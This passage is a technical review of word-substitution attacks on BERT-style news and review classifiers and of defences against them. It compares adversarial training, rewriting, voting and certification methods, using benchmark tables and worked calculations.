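A real shift has 768 numbers for every token, but two are enough to show one training step. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, the step size is 0.03 and the shift's length is limited to 0.05. The first step moves the vector by (0.018, 0.024). If the gradient keeps its direction, the second step brings the shift to (0.036, 0.048), which has length 0.06, so the program shrinks it to (0.03, 0.04). Suppose the model gave the correct topic a probability of 91% at the original vectors and gives it 70% at the shifted ones. The loss has then risen from 0.09 to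 0.36. The program adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss at the shifted vectors, then moves on to the next batch.

PGD updates the parameters using only the gradient from the final shift, while FreeLB also uses the gradients from the intermediate steps. In both methods, the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to real words. Wang and Lin note that researchers often blame this for the methods' limited success against attacks that use real words.

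### Blending a word with its synonyms

DNE and ASCC shift a word's vector only towards those of its synonyms. If $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are a word and its synonyms, and $e(s_j)$ are their vectors, these methods train on blends of the form

$$\hat e = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j\, e(s_j), \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j = 1$$

A blend for "profit" might be 60% "profit", 30% "earnings" and 10% "gain". A swap is a blend that is 100% one word. The set of all blends, called the convex hull, therefore contains every swap on the list, and ASCC trains the model on the worst blend it can find there.

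DNE and ASCC protect BERT less when the attacker's synonym list differs from their own. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave DNE the attacker's list, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 44.9%, compared with 28.7% with a different list. For ASCC, the figures were 39.0% and 28.2%. The two lists overlap heavily, so much of the benefit can be lost even when the lists are fairly similar.

### Eleven defences on the same test

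The TextDefender benchmark compares all these methods on BERT and AG News, with the same limits on every attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
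| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

MixADA adds mixtures of training examples to the attacked texts. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are related to PGD and FreeLB. SAFER and RanMASK also average the model's scores over many randomly altered copies of each text at prediction time.

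The undefended BERT and the one trained on attacked texts show no real difference in clean accuracy: they are 0.1 points apart, or about eight of the 7,600 items. Under TextFooler they differ by 19.5 points, or 195 of 1,000 items, and one gets twice as many right as the other. InfoBERT and FreeLB++ have the same clean accuracy to one decimal place but differ by 19.7 points under attack.

Across all twelve models, the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler is 0.05, so clean accuracy would not help rank them by robustness to the attack.

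With 1,000 items the margin of error is about three points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, and FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT and SAFER are effectively tied under TextFooler. Training on attacked texts also has an advantage over most of the other methods, because it assumes the defender knows which attack to prepare for.

### Why FreeLB++ did so well

FreeLB++, the benchmark's own method, is FreeLB without the limit $\epsilon$ on the shift. Each step has length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps from zero the shift is still at most $t\alpha$ long, and the number of steps now limits its size. Li, Xu and colleagues use 30 steps on AG News.

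They found that earlier work had usually set the limit very low, at around 0.01. At that value, PGD reached 21.8% accuracy under TextFooler. Raising the limit to 0.1 doubled this to 43.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.3%. With no limit, they report 45.2% for PGD and 45.8% for FreeLB. (The PGD figure can't be right if its published success rate of 55.3% is, because together they imply that BERT got more than 100% of the items right before the attack.)

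PGD's poor result in the main table therefore reflects its settings more than the method itself. Li, Xu and colleagues ran the older defences with the settings from the original papers, which mostly aimed to improve clean accuracy, but chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ themselves. Equal tuning would probably shrink FreeLB++'s lead.

The lead also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, slightly below ordinary FreeLB and well below RanMASK.

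The gains also don't carry over reliably to other datasets. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler in its default form, with no limit on the share of words changed, against BERT on the film-review sentences of SST2. PGD raised accuracy under attack from 6.59% to 8.73%, and FreeLB raised it to 8.57%. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) reports larger gains on the same dataset, from 6.32% to 12.63% with PGD and 10.76% with FreeLB. Wang and Lin used only five steps, which may be too few. News items also contain more words that point to the right answer, which may make robust training more effective on AG News. PGD also slows training. On SST2, it took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training for a RoBERTa model.

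### Random replacements against real attacks

Hauser and colleagues tried a much simpler method, which they call data augmentation. It makes training harder without searching for damaging words. For each batch of training items, it uses the gradient to pick the most important words, up to 40% of the text, excluding stop words. It replaces each chosen word with a random neighbour from the counter-fitted embeddings, then adds the altered items to the originals.

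The program is more likely to draw distant neighbours, because attacks tend to use them. Each candidate's chance is proportional to 1 minus its cosine similarity to the original word, so three candidates with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have chances of 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The program never checks whether a replacement makes the model misclassify the text.

Hauser and colleagues compared this with two ways of training on real attacks. In one, they ran TextFooler once over the whole training set and trained a new BERT on the originals plus the 103,026 successful attacks. In the other, they generated new attacks throughout training, using a faster attack designed for the purpose. The table's figures for accuracy under attack are approximations calculated from the success rates.

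| Training method | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success rate | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 84.99% | 14% | 19 minutes |
| Random replacements | 94.82% | 52.37% | 45% | 5.5 hours |
| TextFooler attacks, made once | 94.26% | 56.20% | 41% | 45 hours |
| New attacks during training | 92.83% | 34.54% | 61% | 160 hours |

Training on random replacements worked at least as well as training on 103,026 real TextFooler attacks, and took about an eighth of the time. One reason may be that the real attacks all targeted an earlier BERT. The new model learned to handle those texts, but TextFooler could still search for the new model's weak points. The random method also makes new variations on every pass, and Hauser and colleagues ran it for twelve passes instead of two. Generating new attacks throughout training gave the highest accuracy under attack,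 but took 29 times as long as random replacements.

Because random replacements can prevent so many attacks, Hauser and colleagues conclude that much of BERT's weakness comes from never having seen text with such substitutions in training. This fits their finding that TextFooler's replacements are mostly rare in the training set. A model trained on correctly labelled news items that contain many loosely related words is harder to mislead with those words. The training may also force the model to rely on more of the text, since it alters up to 40% of an item's words, choosing the most important ones. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but replacing words in the same positions with unrelated common words would help.

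After training, TextFooler still succeeded on just over half the items, so unfamiliar words aren't the whole problem. Training also did little against BERT-Attack. With the word-similarity rule added, that attack's success rate fell only from 20.72% to 18.61%, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because BERT-Attack normally uses fairly common words, which were less unfamiliar to the classifier to begin with.

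The result against TextFooler is probably somewhat inflated, too, because Hauser and colleagues took their replacements from the same table of word vectors as the attack and set the same minimum similarity. In TextDefender, sharing the attacker's synonyms added 11 to 16 points.

The benefit shrinks when the attack has to stay closer to the original text. When TextFooler's sentence check compared each new version with the original instead of the previous version, random replacements raised accuracy under attack from 71% to about 80%, a gain of nine points instead of 31.

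### Whether robustness costs clean accuracy

Defences vary in their effect on clean accuracy on AG News, although researchers have long suspected that robustness lowers it. Five of the eleven defences in TextDefender have higher clean accuracy than the undefended BERT, and four others lose no more than 0.6 points. Only ASCC and RanMASK lose more than two. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, random replacements raised clean accuracy by 0.25 points, which could be due to chance.

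Strengthening a single defence often lowers clean accuracy. RanMASK hides random words before classifying a text. When it hid 5% of the words, clean accuracy was 94.5% and accuracy under TextFooler was 21.5%. When it hid 90%, clean accuracy fell to 91.7% and accuracy under attack rose to 37.9%. For FreeLB++, clean accuracy peaked at about five steps and accuracy under TextFooler at 30, so no single number of steps maximised both. Even at 30 steps, though, clean accuracy was higher than the undefended model's.

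In Hauser and colleagues' comparison, training on newly generated attacks instead of random replacements lowered clean accuracy by two points but raised accuracy under attack by about 16. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share $p$ of incoming items has been attacked with TextFooler, overall accuracy is about $94.8 - 49.7p$ with random replacements and $92.8 - 32.1p$ with attacks generated during training. Generating attacks gives higher overall accuracy only if $p$ is above roughly 11%. Few newsrooms would face that many attacks, but a filter that spammers try to evade might.

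Poor replacements may be one reason robust training lowers clean accuracy. If an attack turns a technology story into one about a "desolate bomb" but the training label is still Science/Technology, the model learns to ignore words that indicate the topic. Yoo and Qi's results support this, although they didn't test AG News. They trained BERT on attacks that took replacements either from counter-fitted embeddings or from a masked language model, whose suggestions often change the meaning.

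| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counter-fitted embeddings | Masked language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% |
| MR | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% |
| Yelp | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% |
| SNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% |

Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets with counter-fitted embeddings and fell on all four with the language model. The pattern was the same for RoBERTa. Some of the drop in clean accuracy that seems to come from robustness may therefore come from training on wrong labels.

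### Newer defences, including rewriting

Some newer defences clean up the input and leave the classifier unchanged. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o paraphrase each text, summarise it, and translate it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label is used. For users who can't send their texts to an outside service, they also trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 sentences to imitate the rewriting. They compare both methods with ATINTER, an earlier rewriting defence.

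Their AG News results are for RoBERTa, not BERT.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After PWWS | After TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.58% | 17.33% | 41.52% | 42.96% |
| ATINTER | 93.86% | 74.37% | 63.54% | 64.98% |
| GPT-4o rewriting | 92.42% | 86.28% | 90.25% | 88.09% |
| GPT-2 rewriting | 88.81% | 81.95% | 86.28% | 84.12% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text is labeled "AG News" but contains the results for BERT on SST-2. Each AG News percentage is a whole number divided by 277, so the sample was probably 277 items. That sample size would give the 86.28% figure a margin of error of about four points. Jiang and colleagues list no similarity thresholds, query limits or limits on changed words for their attacks.

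Even with that margin, 86% is far above any result in TextDefender, but the test was much easier. Jiang and colleagues attacked the undefended classifier first and rewrote the altered texts afterwards, so the attack could not adapt to the rewriting. In TextDefender, the attack queries the defended model.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes two related approaches. One hides some of a text's words and has a masked language model fill them in before classification. It was tested on AG News and other datasets against TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters. The other, *DiffuseDef* (2024), leaves the text unchanged. It adds random noise to the vector that BERT produces, removes noise in several steps with a separately trained network, and averages the results of several runs. Across three datasets and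 three attacks, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack was under ten points in the best cases. Finding a successful attack took two to three times as long as with other defences.

Another recent approach, temperature scaling, changes training only by dividing the model's scores by a constant, here about 10, before the softmax in the loss. On SST2, Wang and Lin's version raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 43.27%, with no loss of clean accuracy and hardly any extra training time. PGD and FreeLB achieved far smaller gains on the same data. However, temperature scaling also changes the confidence scores that guide TextFooler's search, so the higher accuracy may mean that the model makes fewer mistakes or only that the attack finds fewer of them.

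In Yoo and Qi's experiments, a BERT trained with A2T labelled attacked reviews much more accurately when the attack could not query it. It correctly labelled 94% of IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT. When TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time, leaving an accuracy of about 32%. The GPT-4o defence has so far been tested only in the first, easier way. Attacking it directly would be expensive, because at TextFooler's usual rate of about 350 queries per news item, GPT-4o would have to produce more than 1,000 rewrites for each item.

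## What a failed attack proves, and what a certificate proves

An attack on a news item can fail because no allowed rewording changes the prediction, or because the search missed one that does. Accuracy under attack counts the item as correct either way, so it can overstate robustness. A certificate rules out a missed rewording for a single item, because it is a mathematical proof that no allowed rewording changes the correct prediction. Certified accuracy, the share of test items with such a proof, can understate robustness, because the proof method can fail on an item even when no allowed rewording would change its prediction.

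### The order of the accuracies

Fix one set of allowed substitutions $S(x)$ for each item, and suppose that the attack tries only texts from that set. Then

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack} \le \text{clean accuracy}$$

This follows from looking at one item at a time. If an item has a certificate, the model labels every text in $S(x)$ correctly, so the item counts towards robust accuracy. Any item that counts towards robust accuracy also survives the attack, because no search of $S(x)$ can find a mistake. An item can survive the attack only if the model labelled the original correctly.

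Suppose a model labels 946 of 1,000 items correctly, 710 of them survive an attack, and 430 of those have certificates. Robust accuracy is then between 43% and 71%. The other 280 items that survived are undecided, because the attack failed on them but no proof rules out a successful one. The range can only narrow, as a better search lowers the upper bound or a better method of proof raises the lower one.

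A model's accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that any method can certify for the same set of altered texts. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 14.2%, so no method could certify that model on more than 14.2% of those items for a set containing TextFooler's altered texts.

### Combinations that a greedy search misses

TextFooler chooses a replacement for one word before trying the next, so it can miss a pair of replacements that together would change the model's label. For example, suppose the model labels the invented headline "Carrier posts record quarter" as Business, and only "posts" and "quarter" have replacements. The table gives the probability of Business for each combination.

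| | quarter | period |
|---|---|---|
| posts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| mails | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| sets | 0.80 | 0.41 |

TextFooler first replaces "posts" with "mails", the synonym that lowers the probability of Business most. Replacing "quarter" as well lowers it to 0.58, but the model still predicts Business, so the attack fails. TextFooler never tries "Carrier sets record period", which the model labels Sports with a probability of 0.52.

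*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a local search that can reverse its choices. At each step, the search tries every way of adding a replacement, restoring an original word, or exchanging one replacement for another. It makes the most helpful change and stops when none helps. On this headline, its first two replacements would also be "mails" and then "period", but its third step would exchange "mails" for "sets" and succeed.

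Greedy searches work best when each swap has less effect after others are in place, a property called submodularity. Liu and colleagues checked 100 texts each from AG News, SST-2 and IMDB, and found submodularity in only one of the 300, a text from SST-2. In one film review, a swap raised BERT's probability of a negative verdict by 0.0000029 on its own and by 0.0000048 after another swap. Both effects are far too small to change the label, but they show that swaps can reinforce each other.

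They then ran the local search under the substitution rules of existing attacks, so that only the search differed.

| Substitution rules | Dataset and model | Success rate, original search | Success rate, local search | Queries, original search | Queries, local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR, BERT | 78.59% | 92.94% | 128 | 614 |
| TextFooler | SNLI, BERT | 88.90% | 95.85% | 69 | 279 |
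| PWWS | AG News, WordCNN | 81.49% | 87.54% | 75 | 173 |
| PWWS | AG News, character-level CNN | 74.33% | 82.62% | 75 | 165 |

On MR, the share of attacks on BERT that failed dropped from 21.4% to 7.1%, so about two thirds of its apparent resistance came from the weakness of the search. On AG News, the local search removed about a third of the failures for both networks. Neither network is BERT, but if the local search removed the same share of failures for Hauser and colleagues' model, accuracy under TextFooler's rules would fall from 14.2% to between 9% and 10%.

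The experiment covered texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. Liu and colleagues left out shorter texts because some may have no successful rewording, in which case a failed attack is the correct result.

A failed local search isn't a proof either, because it stops at a text that no single change improves, even though changing two words at once might. Liu and colleagues prove that under submodularity the search reaches at least half of the best possible value, provided some word has more than two candidates. But hardly any of the texts they checked satisfied submodularity, and half of the best value may not be enough to change a label.

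### Confidence scores that hide the mistakes

Both kinds of search depend on the model's confidence scores. A model can therefore make an attack fail without labelling a single text differently. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by dividing the scores by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p(c \mid x; T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

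Changing the temperature keeps the largest score the largest, so the predicted topic never changes. A temperature well below 1 pushes the model's confidence in that topic towards 100%, and a very high one pushes the model towards an even split across the topics.

Suppose an item has scores of 6 for Business, 1 for Science/Technology and 0 for the other two topics. At a temperature of 1, the probability of Business is 98.8%. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores become 60, 10, 0 and 0, and the probability of Business is less than 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The table adds two invented swaps, one nearly harmless and one useful to an attacker.

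| Text | Scores | Confidence at $T=1$ | Shortfall from 1 at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 1, 0, 0 | 98.8% | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| Nearly harmless swap | 5.8, 1, 0, 0 | 98.6% | $1 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| Useful swap | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 94.1% | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker can see which swap to keep. At 0.1 he usually can't, because most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so all three confidences round to exactly 1. TextFooler finds no swap that lowers the confidence and leaves the word unchanged, even though two or three swaps like the useful one might have changed the predicted topic.

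Raina and colleagues ran their main tests on DeBERTa, a later BERT-style model, with Rotten Tomatoes film-review sentences. At a very low temperature, TextFooler's word ranking had an average correlation of only 0.29 with its ranking at the normal temperature. Accuracy under attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, while clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%.

An attacker can undo the effect by calibrating the model. The attacker chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled items, attacks a copy of the model whose scores are rescaled by that temperature, and submits the altered texts to the original. The attacker needs the raw scores, or probabilities with enough digits to recover them.

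| Version of DeBERTa | Accuracy under TextFooler | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Same model at a very low temperature | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| PGD without them | 19.92% | 19.90% |

The overconfidence of DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, was unintended. Raina and colleagues traced it to an implementation detail, a step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every parameter update. When they added the same step to PGD, accuracy under attack appeared to reach 58.02%, but calibration removed the whole gain. PGD without the step kept its much smaller gain, so adversarial training doesn't always create false robustness.

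They also attacked DeBERTa on 1,000 AG News items. Accuracy under TextFooler was 31.63% at the normal temperature, 84.79% when the model was overconfident and 59.17% when it was underconfident. For any given text, the three versions output the same label, so each altered text that fools the normal version also fools the other two. Their robust accuracy on those items is therefore the same, at most 31.63%. This holds even though they don't report a calibrated result for these versions on AG News. DDi-AT scored 88.08%, but it is a separately trained model, so how much of its score reflects real robustness is still unknown.

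Calibration was less effective on the underconfident model for film reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler was 21.89% after calibration, but fell to 17.82% when Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which an attack lowered accuracy most. They recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation, with calibration as the minimum. Reusing texts altered to fool another model is a poor substitute. DDi-AT had 52.47% accuracy on texts made for the ordinary DeBERTa, compared with 18.36% under attack after calibration.

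The check also applies to training at a high temperature, the defence that did so well for Wang and Lin on SST2. Raina and colleagues calibrated their models before attacking them and found a real but smaller benefit on Rotten Tomatoes, where accuracy under attack rose from 18.79% to 26.83%. With the full AG News training set, it fell from 29.46% at a temperature of 1 to 23.50% at 20, but with only 10,000 training items it rose from 32.33% to 38.33%. They have no explanation for the difference.

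### Voting over reworded copies

Hauser and colleagues combined their training on random replacements with a vote over eight randomly reworded copies of each text. They ran the vote ten times and averaged the results because the copies differ from run to run. They also tried the vote on an ordinary BERT.

| Defence on AG News | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random replacements | 94.82% | 52.37% |
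| The same, with a vote over reworded copies | 93.84% | 3.93% |
| The same, with 5% of tokens masked instead | 93.72% | 14.11% |
| Ordinary training, with a vote over reworded copies | 87.89% | 10.32% |

TextFooler attacked the model without the vote and succeeded on 52.37% of the items. The vote then restored the correct topic for 92.49% of those altered texts, which gives the published success rate of 52.37% × (1 − 0.9249) = 3.93%. That rate implies an accuracy of about 90%, but only on texts altered to fool the model alone, not the model and the vote together.

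TextFooler stops just past the boundary between two topics, so most random rewordings of its texts can easily fall back on the correct side. A vote over four reworded copies reversed 92.13% of the attacks, and a vote over 32 reversed only slightly more, 92.97%. An attacker who knew about the vote would keep changing words until the classifier got most of the rewordings wrong too.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would face the vote and the model together. They expect the whole system to be hard to attack, because the search could no longer reliably identify which words to replace, but they leave the test to future work. A result for SAFER, which also votes over copies with random synonyms, is reason for caution. When TextDefender's attacks queried that whole system, its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8%. The two experiments differ in training and attack rules, so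 the kind of test can't account for the whole gap.

A test that adapts to the defence would have to aim at the vote itself. For the correct topic $y$ and a rival $k$, the quantity to push below zero is the average margin over random rewordings:

$$\bar m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R(x)}\big[z_y(x') - z_k(x')\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is the program's random rewording of $x$. Every query would have to go through all eight copies and return the summed scores, not just the winning topic. At TextFooler's usual 357 queries per item, that means about 2,900 runs of BERT.

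The attack would also have to handle noise, since the same text gets different scores each time. Suppose the measured margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a swap lowers its average by 0.5. With one vote for each text, the margin will look higher after the swap 36% of the time. Averaging 16 votes for each text cuts this to 8% but requires 16 times as many votes. A researcher who controls the system could instead remove some of the noise by reusing the same random choices for both texts.

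Finally, the researcher would have to test each altered text on fresh copies and report how often the vote misclassifies it. A single wrong answer may be due to chance, but a sender who can resubmit a message may need only one. If the vote misclassifies a text 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts is 64%.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation can prove that an item is safe without trying the altered texts one by one. For each word, the program collects the vectors of the word and all its allowed replacements, and records the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. It then uses these ranges to compute bounds layer by layer through the network, ending with a range for each topic's score. If the bottom of the correct topic's range is above the top of every other topic's range, no combination of allowed replacements can change the prediction.

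If each number in a layer's input has midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$, a linear layer $z = Wx + b$ gives the range

$$W\mu + b - |W|\,r \;\le\; z \;\le\; W\mu + b + |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. One calculation covers every combination of swaps, including the quadrillions that a news item can have.

The drawback is that the box also contains points that are not the vector of any word. Suppose a word's vector has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the margin of Business over the only other class is $2x_1 - 3x_2 - 0.5$.

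| Point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| profit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| earnings | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| gain | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Worst corner of the box | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

All three words give a positive margin, so the model is right whichever one the text contains. But the box also includes the combination of the lowest $x_1$ and the highest $x_2$, where the margin is negative. The method can't certify the item, so the item would count towards robust accuracy but not certified accuracy. If the constant were −0.3 instead of −0.5, the worst margin would be 0.1 and the proof would succeed.

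Each further layer can widen the ranges, because the method again treats numbers as independent when they aren't. BERT has 12 layers, and its attention mechanism multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interval methods did not yet scale to large models and datasets. Developers therefore train smaller networks to keep the ranges narrow, which can greatly reduce clean accuracy. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports that such training lowered the clean accuracy of a convolutional network from 89.7% to 81.7% on IMDB and from 72.6% to 63.1% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset with ten topics. The same training raised accuracy under three attacks on IMDB from below 3% to about 76%.

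### Certificates from a random vote

Randomised smoothing doesn't need to follow ranges through the network, so it can be used with BERT. It certifies a vote over random versions of the text. *CluCERT* (2025), which masks words and puts similar ones in their place, defines the smoothed classifier as

$$g(w) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(T(w)) = c\big]$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary classifier and $T(w)$ is a random alteration of the text $w$. The certificate applies to $g$, not to $f$. It works because similar texts have many random versions in common, so their votes can't differ much.

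The argument is simplest for masking, as in RanMASK. Suppose each copy of a text with $n$ words shows $k$ of them and hides the rest, and an attacker replaces $m$ words. A copy that hides all $m$ is the same whether it comes from the original or from the altered text. The share of copies that can differ is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The correct topic can lose at most this share of the vote. If it has more than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ of the vote on the original text, it keeps a majority whatever the attacker writes in those $m$ places. The requirements below are for a 43-word news item with four words left unmasked, roughly the 90% masking rate that TextDefender used.

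| Words replaced | Copies that can differ | Vote share needed on the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 40.2% | 90.2% |
| 6 | 46.5% | 96.5% |
| 7 | 52.3% | impossible |

By this argument, the method can certify an item against at most six changed words, even if the classifier labels every copy correctly. TextFooler replaces nine or ten words of an average item, so the method could not certify most of its texts. Hiding more words raises the limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to use.

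A vote with random synonyms, as in SAFER, gives a guarantee that depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. Suppose the program replaces each word with a random member of its list, and all the lists are equally long. If "profit" and "earnings" share 90% of their lists, swapping one for the other can move at most 10% of the vote. Nine such swaps can move at most $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%, which is too much for a certificate. If the lists were identical, the swaps would have no effect on the vote.

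The program can't calculate the vote over all possible copies, so it estimates the vote shares from a sample. If 950 of 1,000 copies vote for Business, the true share is above about 92% with 99.9% confidence, which is enough to certify the item against five replaced words in the masking example. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike one from interval bounds. Eight copies, the number in Hauser and colleagues' defence, are far too few. Even if all eight agreed, the true share would only be above about 69% with 95% confidence.

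SAFER's 31.8% and RanMASK's 37.9% in TextDefender are accuracies under TextFooler, not certified accuracies. Apart from random variation in the vote, certified accuracy on the same items can't be higher than these figures if the certificate covers the texts TextFooler found.

### What the S-GBT figures measure

Bouri and colleagues' June 2026 paper reports "90.7% certified robust accuracy", but not for BERT or AG News. Its models are a convolutional network and a two-directional LSTM, and its datasets are IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. S-GBT limits how steeply a network's output can change with its input and how quickly that steepness can itself change. For a shift $\delta$ in the input, the paper proves that output $i$ changes by at most

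$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

where $M$ bounds the first derivatives and $T$ the second. Training adds a penalty that keeps both small.

In principle, this inequality could certify individual items, but the experiments don't measure how many it certifies. The 90.7% is the convolutional network's accuracy on Yahoo! Answers under an attack called PSO, measured on 1,000 items that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. A stronger search could lower this accuracy.

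The reported result is also higher because it counts only items the model classified correctly before the attack. S-GBT's clean accuracy on Yahoo! Answers was only 63.3%, so its accuracy under attack over all items would be about 57%. GBM, the same group's previous method, had a clean accuracy of 72.8% and kept 67.3% of its correct answers under attack, or about 49% of all items. Including the initial mistakes reduces S-GBT's lead from 23.4 points to about eight.

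### Why one synonym list does not cover another

A certificate covers only the set of texts for which the program proved it. If the synonym list for "profit" contains "earnings" and "gain", the proof does not cover "benefit". The certificate holds for a second list only if the first list allows every text that the second allows. Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic.

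One uncovered word puts a text outside the certified set, so even a large overlap between the certified word list and the attacker's can leave many texts uncovered. If the certified list contains 90% of the words an attacker uses, and the swaps are independent, only 39% of the attacker's texts with nine swaps consist entirely of covered words.

Bouri and colleagues' experiments have this difficulty. They define the allowed replacements as up to eight near neighbours in GloVe, a table of ordinary word vectors. But their three attacks normally take words from WordNet, counter-fitted embeddings and HowNet, a database that breaks meanings into smaller units. Unless the researchers restricted the attacks to the GloVe neighbours, the attacks could succeed even against a valid certificate. Accuracy under attack could then be lower than certified accuracy without contradiction, because the two figures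 would apply to different sets of replacements.

A defender can avoid this problem by certifying a larger set. For TextFooler, that could mean allowing all 50 neighbours of every word and ignoring the sentence-similarity check, whose effect depends on the order of the swaps. The proof would hold whichever version of the check the attacker used, but it would be much harder to obtain, and the model would have to keep its label for many replacements that aren't synonyms. Masking needs no list of neighbours because its guarantee covers any replacement word, but only up to a fixed number of places in the text.
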